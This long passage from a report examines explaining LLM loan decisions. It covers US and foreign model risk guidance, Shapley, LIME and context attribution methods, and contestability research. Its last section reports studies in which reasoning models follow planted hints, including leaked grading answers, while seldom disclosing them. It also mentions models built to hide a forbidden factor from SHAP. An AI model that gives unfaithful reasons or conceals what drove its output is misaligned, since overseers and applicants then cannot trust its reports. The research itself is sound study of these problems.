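For fifteen years, US banks worked from SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued on 4 April 2011. Its detailed provisions included a review of every model at least once a year and yearly approval of the bank's policies by the board or its delegates, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Banks also had to get evidence from suppliers about how they had developed their models, and to plan for a supplier's failure.

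On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance sets no timetable for validation and leaves out the explicit demand for contingency plans. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely.

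A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell correctly read this as no exemption from risk management in general, so a bank must still govern its LLM, although this guidance does not set out how.

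The loan memo might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The 2011 definition required a model's output to be quantitative, and the 2026 definition refers to "quantitative estimates", whereas the memo is a page of prose. The scorecard probably remains covered, because a bank normally sets the points by statistical analysis of past loans, though the new definition's requirement that a model be "complex" leaves room for argument. Oddly, the guidance therefore applies to the scorecard, which anyone can explain, but not to the LLM, which nobody can. If the bank used the LLM only to extract figures for the scorecard, the guidance would cover only part of the system.

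The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's booklet for examiners on model risk management, which contained some of the plainest US language on explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet's 2021 edition called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. It also told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' riskiness. SR 26-2 contains little on explainability beyond the passing reference to interpretability measures.

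The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", formally asking for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The request was still only planned in May, when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described an OCC risk report that named "lack of explainability" among the problems of advanced AI. New guidance on outside suppliers, which would affect the use of rented LLMs, is also unfinished. The agencies extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

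By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal approach of keeping agentic AI outside the guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

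### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out, and includes credit decisions in its scope. It calls these systems "super intelligence", following an executive order. The term covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, so it includes the loan memo's LLM even if the LLM judges files no better than a person does. The OCC prepared the framework with help from such a system, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

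The framework has sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and internal audit, which the OCC groups under six "pillars".

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Whether the LLM may recommend a refusal or only summarise the file |
| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for use | How many applicants a bad memo could harm, and whether the bank could put it right |
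| Control | What prevents unsafe or improper results | The officer's review, and checks that notices meet Regulation B |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive, who sees how often officers overrule the memo |
| Resilience | How the bank detects a failure and keeps working | Whether officers can judge files unaided when the supplier's service is down |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Test results, records and audits, including evidence about the supplier |

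Explainability comes under the second pillar. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among nine factors that a bank could weigh when it rates the risk of a use of AI, along with the consequences of the decision, how reversible it is and how much the system does on its own. Under the third pillar, the OCC warns that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. Poor explainability is therefore a reason for a higher risk rating and stronger controls, but it does not by itself rule a system out.

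Much then depends on how the bank classifies the memo. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A bank might classify the memo as internal drafting because an officer signs every refusal. That would be fair if officers often overruled the memo, but if they nearly always followed it, an examiner ought to rate the LLM as a system that makes credit decisions.

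None of this binds the bank. The OCC's bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), presents the framework as support for examiners, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster still regards it as a useful guide to what examiners may consider, so it is sensible for a bank to prepare answers. The framework does not change the bank's duties under Regulation B.

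### What other authorities ask for

For the BIS, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six model risk texts from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. All six cover governance, development and documentation, validation, and monitoring. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but the others imply it where they call for a board to understand a model or a validator to judge its soundness. The survey dates from September 2025 and is already partly out of date, because the US agencies have since withdrawn both American texts and Canada has finalised its text, which was then a draft.

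The texts differed most on models bought from suppliers. The 2011 US guidance let a bank rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons when a supplier withheld details. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rest on the best information available. The Central Bank of the UAE is much stricter and requires a firm to treat a third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, this rule would bar a bank from using a rented LLM for anything the UAE standards cover, and probably an LLM with published parameters too.

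| Authority | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada | Guideline E-23 on model risk management | Draft November 2023, final September 2025, takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), UK | Model risk management principles for banks | Issued May 2023, in effect since May 2024 |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), UK | Existing consumer rules, with no separate AI rulebook | Opened a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026 |
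| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency; a paper on AI model risk | Issued 2018 and 2024; MAS proposed fuller guidelines in November 2025 |
| Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), Switzerland | Guidance on AI governance and risk | Issued December 2024 |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) | Application paper on supervising AI | Issued July 2025, as advice to national supervisors |

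In its draft, OSFI was the most direct about validation, which it expected to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model. In a separate report with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI said that how much explanation is enough depends on what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters and how complex the model is. On that approach, the bank would need to explain the loan memo more fully than the output of an LLM that sorts the post.

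The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A correct mathematical account would not satisfy this definition. The PRA also expects firms to understand a model's merits and limitations and to tell its users about them. For the memo, an honest statement of limitations would have to warn loan officers that the reason given may not be the one that drove the recommendation.

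The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms to communicate in a way that customers can understand, but a clear notice can still give the wrong reason for a decision. In 2026, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. The review can recommend changes, but it does not by itself place new duties on firms.

Under MAS's principles, firms should give people a channel to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and request a review. In its 2024 paper, MAS noted a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative models. FINMA is concerned that nobody can critically assess a result that they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. It looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself, and examined what drove the results and how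 the system behaved under different conditions. For the memo, a validator could at least test how the system behaves under different conditions by running altered files.

As summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the IAIS gives the most practical advice. It says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of AI systems meaningfully, especially where customers or the insurer's solvency are at stake. An insurer could use only simple models, or use a complex one only to challenge and refine a conventional one. It could also pair a complex model with tools that estimate each input's influence, while recognising that these tools have limits. If the insurer still can't explain the model as well as it wants, it should consider human oversight and other safeguards, and document them. This advice implicitly accepts that some useful models will remain partly unexplained.

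Human oversight is a weak fallback if the human only signs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person review each output. In the loan case, that would shift attention from the officer's signature to the executive who approved the memo system and must answer for a pattern of bad refusals.

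Supervisors also need a way to test what firms tell them. Project Noor, which the BIS Innovation Hub set up with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine firms' AI models themselves, using explanation methods and tests of fairness and robustness. No test of it on an LLM appears to be public. A tool that worked on conventional credit models would still be useful, but an examiner would not learn much about the memo from it.

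### Stricter demands on less explainable models

Firms rate their models by risk and check the riskier ones more thoroughly and more often. The rating depends on how much the use matters, how it could affect customers, how complex the model is and how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are. The PRA counts a lack of explainability as one source of complexity. An LLM that advises on loans would therefore get a high rating partly because nobody can explain it, and that rating would bring closer scrutiny of its explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, because it makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

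The principle is sound, since a supervisor has good reason to worry most about an opaque model that makes important decisions. The difficulty is choosing extra scrutiny that helps. A high rating might mean validating the memo system every quarter instead of every two years, but the validator would still have no way to check the stated reason each time. The effort would be better spent on work that doesn't depend on understanding the model, such as running each file several times, comparing refusals across groups of applicants, or limiting what the LLM may decide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and sometimes let a firm use a high-performing model that falls slightly short on explainability, with safeguards.

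These measures can limit the harm from a model that nobody fully understands, but they don't give the bank a true reason to put in the applicant's notice. To find that reason, the bank needs a way to determine whether the income or the debt affected the recommendation.

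## Explanations that point to parts of the input

A bank can start with sensitivity analysis to learn whether the debt affected an LLM's recommendation. Several explanation methods build on this analysis, and researchers call them post hoc because they explain an output after the model has produced it and leave the model unchanged. Many require only the ability to run the model, so a bank can use them on a model it rents.

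Explanations that point to parts of the input are usually attributions or counterfactual explanations. An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output, so a file with two unfavorable facts gets a score for each. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and the analyst has to choose a measure of distance to define "small".

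### Scoring the debt and the late payment

Suppose the bank asks the LLM for an approval score between 0 and 1 and refuses any applicant who scores below 0.45. The bank prepares four versions of the applicant's file, all of which include the uneven income. The last column shows what would happen at a stricter bank.

| Bad facts in the file | Approval score | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
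| Neither | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |
| Debt only | 0.50 | Approve | Refuse |
| Late payment only | 0.60 | Approve | Refuse |
| Both | 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse |

The debt lowers the score by 0.20 when it is the only bad fact, but by 0.40 when the late payment is also there. The Shapley value averages such effects. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. For fact *i* out of *n* facts, the formula is

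*φ<sub>i</sub>* = the sum, over every combination *S* of the other facts, of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score of a file that contains only those facts. With two facts, each weight is ½:

debt: ½ × (0.50 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.30

late payment: ½ × (0.60 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.20

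The two values add up to −0.50, exactly the drop from 0.70 to 0.20. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists this among the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. Two facts with the same effect in every combination also get the same value, and a fact that never changes the score gets zero. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each fact from the full file in turn. It gives −0.40 for the debt and −0.30 for the late payment, a total of −0.70, although the score fell by only 0.50.

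Clearing the debt would raise the applicant's score by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60, even though the debt's Shapley value is −0.30. The two facts together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that extra reduction equally between them. The applicant might therefore misread −0.30 as meaning that clearing the debt would raise the score by only 0.30.

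At the 0.45 threshold, removing either fact reverses the refusal, so the applicant has two correct counterfactuals. Which is "closer" depends on whether the bank regards a large cut in debt as a bigger change than removing one late payment. The one about debt is more useful to the applicant, who can pay down debt but cannot undo a late payment. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation but did not say how to choose between counterfactuals.

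At the 0.65 threshold the attributions are still −0.30 and −0.20, but fixing only one fact doesn't reverse the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem using seven sets of exact rules, including those for US food aid, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had assets above a $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, and each fact barred it from public housing. An LLM correctly cited the assets as a reason, but the family would have been refused again because of the home. Where a refusal had several reasons, the 20 LLMs in the study wrote 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, and 37% of these didn't mention enough to reverse the decision. The five commercial models mentioned enough in 92% to 99% of cases. The study relied on knowing the exact rules, so a bank would find it harder to run the same check on an LLM's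 own decisions, although it can still test the LLM's advice on an edited file.

### SHAP and LIME

The number of combinations doubles with each extra fact, so analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. The best-known set of methods for this is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), from 2017. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP and measures of feature importance were the explanation methods UK financial firms used most in 2024.

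LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered versions of an input, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the fitted weights are the attributions. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how, for text, a list of ones and zeros records which words each version keeps. If LIME counted the four loan files equally, it would give −0.30 and −0.20, the same as the Shapley values, although its weighted sum would miss each score by 0.05. If it ignored the file with neither bad fact, which is furthest from the original, it would give −0.40 and −0.30. Both answers are correct for the files they cover, and the person who runs LIME chooses how much the files further from the original count.

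### What changes when the input is prose

In the loan example, somebody has already picked out two facts. In a real file, the debt might appear as a repayment line in each of six monthly statements. Deleting one line leaves five others, so every line could score close to zero even if the debt caused the refusal. Deleting all six at once would reveal the effect, but the analyst has to think of debt as a factor before testing it.

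Single tokens are usually too small to be useful parts. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", where deleting the 5 leaves a person aged 0. It removes the whole field instead. This works for forms but not for letters, which have no fields.

Deleting a sentence can also make the rest of the text inconsistent. If the bank removes the late payment from the statement, the letter may still contain an apology for it. The model then scores a file unlike anything a real applicant would send, and the change in score reflects both the missing fact and the inconsistency. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) identifies sensitivity to unrealistic inputs as a known weakness of both SHAP and counterfactuals. The analyst could replace the debt with a typical figure instead of deleting it. The test would then show how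 the model responds to ordinary debt rather than to missing debt information, which is probably closer to what the applicant wants to know.

The analyst also has to choose which output to score. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Shapley values are hard to apply to LLMs in general but workable when the response is a single number. For longer outputs, Naudot and colleagues score how similar the whole text is to the original. Another option is to measure how likely the model is to write one chosen sentence again.

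In the loan memo, the explanation depends on which text the bank scores. If it scores the sentence about "unstable income", the gaps between salary payments will rank highest, because the model would probably not have written that sentence without them. To learn why the model recommended refusal, the bank has to score the recommendation itself. Even then, if the model wrote a chain of thought first and the method keeps that text fixed, refusal may remain likely whatever the analyst deletes from the file. Having the model rewrite everything for each version of the file is safer but takes more computation.

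An exact Shapley calculation runs the model on every combination of facts in the file, so the number of calls doubles with each added fact and reaches 2,097,152 with 21 facts. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, reduced this to about 440 calls per applicant by adding the facts in only four randomly chosen orders. At that rate, a bank with 20,000 files a year would need 8.8 million calls.

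Random outputs can also mean that the Shapley values don't add up to the drop in the score. The formula uses the score of the debt-only file twice, once when it adds the debt and once when it adds the late payment. If the model gives 0.50 the first time and 0.54 the second, the late payment's value becomes −0.22 and the total −0.52, which no longer matches the drop. Naudot and colleagues restore the match by storing each score and reusing it. But a stored score may be unusual, so a careful bank would average several runs for each version of the file.

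### Gradients and context attribution

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Someone with access to a model's parameters can compute gradients for every token in one backward pass, without deleting anything. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. But a slight change to the numbers behind the word "late" doesn't correspond to any real change in the file. Some gradient methods report only the size of a gradient, which doesn't show whether a fact helped or hurt the applicant. Chaudhary and colleagues describe gradient methods as often noisy and too computationally demanding for large models.

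Context attribution, a newer approach made for LLMs, traces a sentence the model wrote back to parts of its prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *ContextCite*. Their method splits the prompt's documents into sentences, removes random sets of them, and records how likely the model is to produce the same statement each time. Much like LIME, it then fits a weighted sum, but it pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence text were enough.

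In tests on question answering and news summaries, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients and attention weights. Attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on the others, did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on another, so they aren't a dependable substitute.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. A memo with footnotes to the bank statements gives supporting sources. The loan officer can use the footnotes to check that the income was uneven, but they don't show that the model relied on the cited lines.

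Context attribution works poorly on facts the model has already learned. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then put passages from those documents into the prompt, along with passages the models had never seen, and ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite and *AttriBoT* (2024), a version of leave-one-out that needs less compute. A useful passage should keep its rank whether or not the model has already learned its content. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56. The scores were also a poor guide to whether the model had already learned a passage's content. The best method got this right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

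For a bank, this matters more for the lending policy than for the applicant's records. An LLM has never seen this applicant's statements in training, but it has surely read that high debt is risky. If the lending policy in the prompt makes the same point, deleting it may not change the output, and the policy will then score near zero even though the model followed it.

### Tests on loans and other records

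AlMarri and colleagues turned records from LendingClub, a US lending platform, into prompts and asked three small open LLMs how likely each borrower was to repay. They compared the LLMs with LightGBM, a conventional model trained on past loans. LightGBM ranked a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one 73% of the time, and the best LLM, Gemma-2-9B, did so 67% of the time.

SHAP values for 250 applicants showed that the LLMs and LightGBM relied on many of the same facts, such as the platform's risk grade and the borrower's income. But loan length ranked third for LightGBM and had almost no effect on two of the LLMs. Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment and lowered the LLMs' estimates. The LLMs' direction is more intuitive, so a difference from a conventional model is not necessarily an error.

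Each LLM also stated whether a fact would make repayment more or less likely. All three said that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes it less likely. At high ratios, Gemma's SHAP values showed the opposite effect, so its statement didn't match its behaviour. For the risk grade, the LLMs' statements agreed with their SHAP values. The paper concludes that the LLMs' explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but a close comparison of two facts doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

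*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a broader test by much of the same team, used four small open LLMs to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance workers' licences. The LLMs labelled each fact's effect as positive, neutral or negative, with a brief reason, and the researchers derived the same kind of label from SHAP. The labels matched for 29% to 57% of facts, depending on the model, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On the loan data, the best model matched on 8 of 12 facts and the worst on 3.

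It isn't clear how much of the mismatch is due to the LLMs. The SHAP values are estimates from only four random orders. The models also did poorly at the tasks, with some close to guessing, so the measured effects of facts on their predictions may be mostly noise. All four models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the result may not hold for the far stronger models that a bank could rent in late 2026. The models were also asked about each fact in general, not about the reason for any one decision.

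Chaudhary and colleagues checked attributions by deleting parts of the input. They trained an 8-billion-parameter LLM to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then removed fields in order of their attributions. The LLM's confidence in its original prediction fell faster than when they removed fields at random or in the order of importance from XGBoost, a conventional model. The two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.65. A bank therefore shouldn't explain an LLM's decision by explaining a conventional model trained on the same data, even if the two usually agree.

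Some firms may want to use an LLM to turn attributions into a readable notice. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this with several models, all of which copied at least 90% of the facts' values correctly. Problems arose when the attributions didn't fit the decision. In a third of the cases in a set of student records, the three most important facts all favoured a pass, and two of the models sometimes presented favourable facts as risks to justify a predicted fail. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of LLM-written credit explanations, warns that fluent writing makes a baseless reason more persuasive. LLMs do worse without attributions to work from. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that LLMs' own rankings of credit factors agreed only partly with SHAP. A bank can avoid these problems by using the attributions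 to fill in a fixed template instead.

*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) instead makes the attributions part of the decision. For each factor, the LLM repeatedly compares the same case with and without it, and the method adds up the average differences to get the final estimate. The attributions therefore explain the estimate exactly, much as points explain a scorecard's total, but they don't explain why the LLM judged each difference as it did.

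### Where attributions go wrong

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of post hoc methods: inaccuracy, instability, inability to generalise, lack of ground truth and misleading interpretations.

A single number per fact cannot accurately describe facts that interact. Suppose the score stayed at 0.70 with either bad fact alone and fell to 0.20 only with both. Each fact would get −0.25, which suggests two separate moderate effects, although neither fact lowers the score by itself. Some versions of SHAP also score pairs of facts, but 21 facts make 210 pairs, far more than an applicant could use.

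Instability means that a small change to the input can produce a very different explanation. Sampling also makes explanations vary, since an estimate from four random orders may differ from one based on another four. The bank can at least measure this variation by repeating the calculation. It has a fairly solid basis for naming debt if debt ranks first in 19 of 20 repeats, but not if debt and income swap places half the time.

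Attributions are local explanations, so they don't generalise to other applicants. The same debt lowers the score by 0.40 points for someone with a late payment and by 0.20 for someone without one.

The most serious limit may be that nobody has a list of an LLM's true reasons to check an attribution against. Researchers use substitute tests, such as deleting the top-scoring parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Trinh and colleagues found that these tests favour methods that work the same way as the test. ContextCite, which fits its weights to random deletions, scored up to 0.97 on a test of how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions. When they tested whether the model needed a method's top passage to answer correctly, ContextCite scored 0.38 and a rival method, TracLLM, scored 0.61 on one of the models. A supplier that reports a high "faithfulness"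 score should therefore state which test produced it.

Explanations can mislead by accident, as when an applicant reads −0.30 as the gain from clearing the debt, but firms can also mislead deliberately. Researchers have shown that a firm can build a model that uses a forbidden factor on real files but not on the artificial ones SHAP generates, so that the attributions hide it. A firm could mislead people more easily by choosing how to group the facts, what to compare them with, or which of several true counterfactuals to disclose. In the loan case, the bank could mention the late payment, which the applicant can't change, and omit the debt. Committing to a method before seeing any results would remove much of this freedom.

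*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that each explanation come with a card stating what the explanation does and doesn't guarantee. Its card for SHAP shows several explanations side by side, so readers can see whether they are stable, and indicates whether they connect to the prediction. They can connect only if the facts don't interact strongly, a condition that is hard for an LLM to meet.

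### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue on mathematical grounds that even a perfect account of how a model behaved may not help an applicant overturn its decision. They call a bank's refusal of a loan incorrect, relative to a set of facts about the applicant, if the true probability that people with those facts will repay meets the bank's own threshold. An explanation shows only how the model's output changes with its input, so to find a mistake the applicant also needs a belief about how a good model would behave.

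Suppose we believe that very similar people should get the same decision, but a counterfactual shows that the model refuses the applicant with debt repayments at 45% of income and would approve at 44%. If the belief is right, the model has made a mistake in at least one of these cases. But the mistake could be the approval at 44%, in which case the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that such a conflict shows that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, but doesn't show that the applicant's own decision was wrong.

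LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it shows that more debt raises the approval score, although more debt should never help. If LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's scores for similar files must be wrong, but correcting them might not change any decision. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions, such as "any late payment", under which the model almost always makes the same decision on similar files. If these conflict with a sound rule about who deserves a loan, the model has again decided some similar case wrongly, though perhaps not this one. The theorems don't cover SHAP, which is discussed only in a footnote that rejects one variant for relying heavily on files far from the applicant's.

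Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.
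- **A false fact in the record,** if correcting it would change the decision. To find this out, the applicant needs to see the recorded facts and to test a limited number of changes on the model.
- **Evidence that the model never considered,** such as the new twelve-month contract if an earlier summary had left it out.

They argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to this evidence, and that a firm that supplies only standard explanations hasn't done enough to let people contest a decision. The first kind of evidence would be hard to get for the loan memo, because a bank can't retrain a rented LLM 100 times, and running the same model repeatedly measures only its randomness.

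The mathematics seems sound, but the conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only some methods and some common-sense beliefs, and set aside objections based on discrimination. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) agrees that counterfactuals, as firms now use them, are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, but argues that a modified approach could make decisions easier to contest.

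Counterfactuals can also supply part of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues ask for. If the applicant proves that the late payment was someone else's, a counterfactual can show that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. A bank that trusts its model would then have no good reason to uphold the refusal.

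## Whether a model's own stated reasons are the real ones

Testing altered files can take hundreds of calls to an LLM, whereas asking the model why it recommended refusal takes one. The answer will be fluent and will probably repeat the memo's "unstable income". Such answers contain information about how a model behaves, but they leave out important causes too often for a bank to copy them into the applicant's notice unchecked.

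### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

The memo's reason, "unstable income", is plausible because the statements do show uneven income and a loan officer would find it convincing. It is faithful only if the uneven income helped cause the recommendation. To check, the bank can edit the file so that the applicant earns the same total in equal monthly amounts, then run the model 20 times. If it still recommends refusal every time, that is evidence that the stated reason is not faithful.

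The bank can't yet call the reason false, because either problem alone might be enough for a refusal, as in the public housing case that Arunkumar V studied. The table shows what the model would recommend if only the debt mattered and if either problem alone were enough.

| Income | Debt repayments | If only debt matters | If either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 45% of income | Refuse | Refuse |
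| Steady | 45% of income | Refuse | Refuse |
| Uneven | 20% of income | Approve | Refuse |
| Steady | 20% of income | Approve | Approve |

Steadying the income leads to a refusal in both columns, so the bank also has to test a lower debt with the income left uneven. If the model then recommends approval, the debt drove the refusal and the memo gave the wrong reason.

An LLM can give wrong reasons that sound convincing. In a worked example in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, an LLM received a borrower's SHAP and LIME scores and wrote a paragraph that attributed the borrower's risk to age, income, home ownership status and a plan to fund a venture. According to the scores, the age, income and venture all lowered the risk. The paragraph also omitted the largest factor, that the loan equalled a year's income. A loan officer who saw only the paragraph would have had little reason to doubt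 it. The LLM was explaining another model's decision, however, so the example doesn't measure how well LLMs explain their own.

A model can state its reasons before its answer, as in a chain of thought, or after it, as in the memo. Text written after the answer can't have influenced it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Most of the research is about chains of thought.

### How researchers test a stated reason

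The most common test adds a hint to the model's input and checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Suppose the model recommends approval for 100 files. The bank adds the line "the branch manager thinks this one should be refused" to each file, and the model now recommends refusal for 40 of them. If the reasoning mentions the manager in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 files don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

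Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead argued for whichever answer they had picked.

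Another test is to edit the model's chain of thought. The bank could cut the reasoning off after its first sentence and make the model give its recommendation immediately. It could also change "the income is uneven" to "the income is steady" and leave the file unchanged. If the recommendation stays the same, the reasoning the bank cut or changed probably had little influence. Suppliers of commercial models often don't let customers edit the reasoning, so this test is easier on a model the bank runs itself.

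In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced a way to test Claude models' chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect of these edits on the answers varied substantially by task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions what such a test measures. If a model can find the answer without written steps, removing them will change its answer little. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", which was unnecessary but not false.

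A third approach has the model predict its own behaviour. The bank asks the model whether it would have recommended approval if the applicant's debt repayments had been 30% of income, then runs the file with that figure and compares the result with the prediction. Repeated over many changes, the share of correct predictions shows how well the model can describe what its decisions depend on. This suits lending better than planted hints do, because the bank can test the facts that matter to an applicant.

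### How often reasoning models mention a hint

The best-known results on reasoning models come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They inserted six kinds of hint:

- the opinion of a Stanford professor
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
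- a visual pattern that marked one option
- data about the question that included its answer
- a piece of grading code that revealed the expected answer
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer

Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers only modestly increased how often the models mentioned hints before the gains levelled off. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint, the models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

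Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable parameters, using 498 questions and somewhat more explicit hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

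The disclosure rate depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for answers from an illicit source, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and only 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The last figure is relevant to lenders because an applicant who reapplies after a year may have the old refusal on file, and a model could follow that refusal while citing only income in its memo.

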